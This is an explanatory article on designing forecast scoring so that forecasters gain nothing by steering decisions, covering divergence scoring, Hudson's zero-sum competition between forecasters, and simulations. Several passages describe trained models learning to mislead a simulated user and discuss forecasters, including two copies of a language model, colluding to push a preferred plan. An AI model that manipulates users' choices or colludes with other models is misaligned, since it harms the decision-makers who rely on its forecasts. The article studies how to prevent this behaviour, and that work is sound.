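A forecaster gains from steering because it lowers the entropy part of the expected loss, so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the divergence. In the ballot example, the 80% forecast has a divergence of 0.014 and the accurate 60% forecast has none, so exaggerating no longer improves the score. The method doesn't need a conditional forecast, as long as some accurate forecast exists.

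To calculate the divergence exactly, the decision-maker would need to know the true probability, in which case she wouldn't need a forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show that she can estimate it from repeated outcomes. For the Brier score, if an action has been tried n times after forecast f and a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeeded, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first term is too large on average, because the success rate in a small sample differs from the true probability by chance. The second term corrects for this. If the forecast was 50% and six out of ten attempts succeeded, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.027 = −0.017. A real divergence can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average, which is enough for the incentive to work.

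The method needs at least two outcomes for each action people take after the same forecast. That is feasible for a website that makes the same prediction about many similar visitors, but not for a national election. The estimates are also noisy, so a model trained on them might learn slowly.

Scoring the divergence removes the reward for lying about plan A, but it doesn't penalise the lie. Both strategies in the table score zero, because the forecaster is accurate about whichever plan the decision-maker chooses. If she gives every plan some chance of being chosen, only honest forecasts score zero. The three accurate forecasts in the bank-run example also all have zero divergence, so the method doesn't favour any of them.

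### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method also removes the entropy, but it uses a second forecaster instead of repeated outcomes. Each forecaster's score is its own proper score minus its rival's:

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasters' predictions for the chosen action, q is the true distribution of outcomes for that action, and s is any symmetric, strictly proper score. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

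Both forecasters are predicting the same event, so the entropy term is the same for both and cancels when the rival's score is subtracted from the forecaster's. This leaves the rival's divergence minus the forecaster's own. If one of them gets the decision-maker to pick a more predictable plan, both proper scores rise by the same amount and neither gains an advantage.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, she believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster is honest and the other gives plan A a 20% chance of success. She believes the honest forecast of 50% and picks plan A, and the liar falls 0.22 behind. If the liar instead gives plan B a 60% chance, she picks plan B, and the liar falls 0.25 behind because plan B succeeds only a quarter of the time.

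If both forecasters give plan A a 20% chance, she picks plan B and they tie. But either could then tell the truth about plan A and win by 0.22, so this is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither can gain by changing only its own forecast). Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium they are honest about the best action and the decision-maker takes it.

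The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but they don't have to be exactly right about them either. The decision-maker can create a strict incentive for accuracy by randomising among actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, she can leave out any action she would refuse to take if she knew the truth. In another version, she takes any action the forecasters disagree about. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, but a tiny difference between their forecasts could make her take a terrible one.

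By Hudson's uniqueness theorem, no other symmetric scoring rule can give these incentives for every set of preferences the decision-maker might have. The designer can choose only s and an extra amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers must build in the competition deliberately. The theorem doesn't rule out payment by utility, which isn't symmetric because it treats good and bad outcomes differently.

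Subtracting another forecast's score does not always remove the incentive to lie. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets that pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast, but pay nothing for forecasts about actions that nobody takes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will build whichever project the market rates more likely to profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company builds wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. Entropy cancels here too, but the mistake in the earlier solar forecast gives her a reason to get solar built.

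### Experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes

Hudson tested zero-sum competition in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated user with a randomly generated utility function chose actions at random, with higher probability for those forecast to lead to outcomes it valued more.

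Hudson trained the models on the logarithmic score and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the user's choice by letting the gradient pass through it. One group trained this way with no remedy. In a group called "exact", each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In a third group, randomly switching off parts of each model produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed. Hudson applied the same random switching to all three groups so that it would not explain the results.

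The models with no remedy became the most accurate about the actions the user took. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving when the drop began. Hudson explains that the problem gets worse during training. The more wrong a model is about an action, the more it gains by discouraging the user from taking it, and correcting the forecast would make the user more likely to take it.

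Both competing groups kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the user's utility kept rising. They were more accurate across all actions than the models with no remedy and produced higher utility, and both differences were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to mislead the user. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the user's choice. This matches the mathematical prediction, because identical forecasts always tie, whatever the user chooses. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the misleading behaviour faster than blocking the gradient did, and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ about an action, the more accurate one gains if the user takes it, which helps to correct old mistakes.

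The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the two forecasts or added more forecasters. They show that competition can remove a strong incentive to steer that forecasters would otherwise learn in training. But for developers who can block the gradient, the evidence for competition is the more modest advantage in the second experiment. Competition may matter more when developers or customers select forecasters by their live results, because there is then no gradient to block, but the experiments did not test this case.

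### Unequal knowledge, collusion and vague actions

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that wind has a 40% chance of profit, which both forecasters know, and solar has a 35% chance, but one forecaster mistakenly thinks it is 10%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the company builds wind and the two tie. If it claims that solar has a 41% chance, the company builds solar, the worse project. Its solar forecast is off by 6 percentage points and its rival's by 25, so it wins by an average of 0.059 under the Brier score.

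This incentive is hard to remove because it also limits lying. If a forecaster tells a big lie about an action nobody is going to take, a rival can profit by getting the decision-maker to take it. The same tactic works against an honest mistake. In Hudson's experiments, the random switching gave the competing forecasters slightly different information without causing dishonesty, but larger differences might cause it. If the decision-maker can measure utility, she could instead pay one forecaster for recommending a good action and another for predicting its result. This would work even if the two had different information.

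Forecasters might also collude, but Hudson finds in a 2024 preprint that the ability to coordinate can help. If the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, the forecasters might all understate how good the best action is, and no single one could shift the average enough to correct it. A group could correct it together and gain at the expense of any forecasters that kept understating it.

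That result assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. If both wanted plan B for some other reason, they could agree to give plan A a 20% chance. They would tie at zero, as they would if both were honest, so colluding would not lower their scores. Two copies of one language model would be convenient to use as the two forecasters, but they might coordinate easily and would probably share many of the same mistakes.

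All the methods that use conditional forecasts also depend on describing the actions in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, which might lead them to order something cheap there and make the prediction come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this, but the list would be very long. Hudson proves that the diner can find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. Only one comparison is needed if another forecaster first predicts which option the diner will choose.

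Forecasting the outcome for each possible response suits a diner or a hospital better than an electorate, because the response to a ballot forecast consists of thousands of separate decisions about whether to vote. A forecaster could give the measure's chances of passing at each level of turnout, but readers would then want to know what turnout to expect, and a forecast of turnout can itself change how many people vote.

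Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings, especially with real data. Boeken and colleagues tested their divergence estimates only on simulated decisions between two actions, with at most 46 outcomes at a time. Neither set of experiments involved people who could misunderstand a list of conditional forecasts, ignore it, or respond in a way nobody had thought to include.
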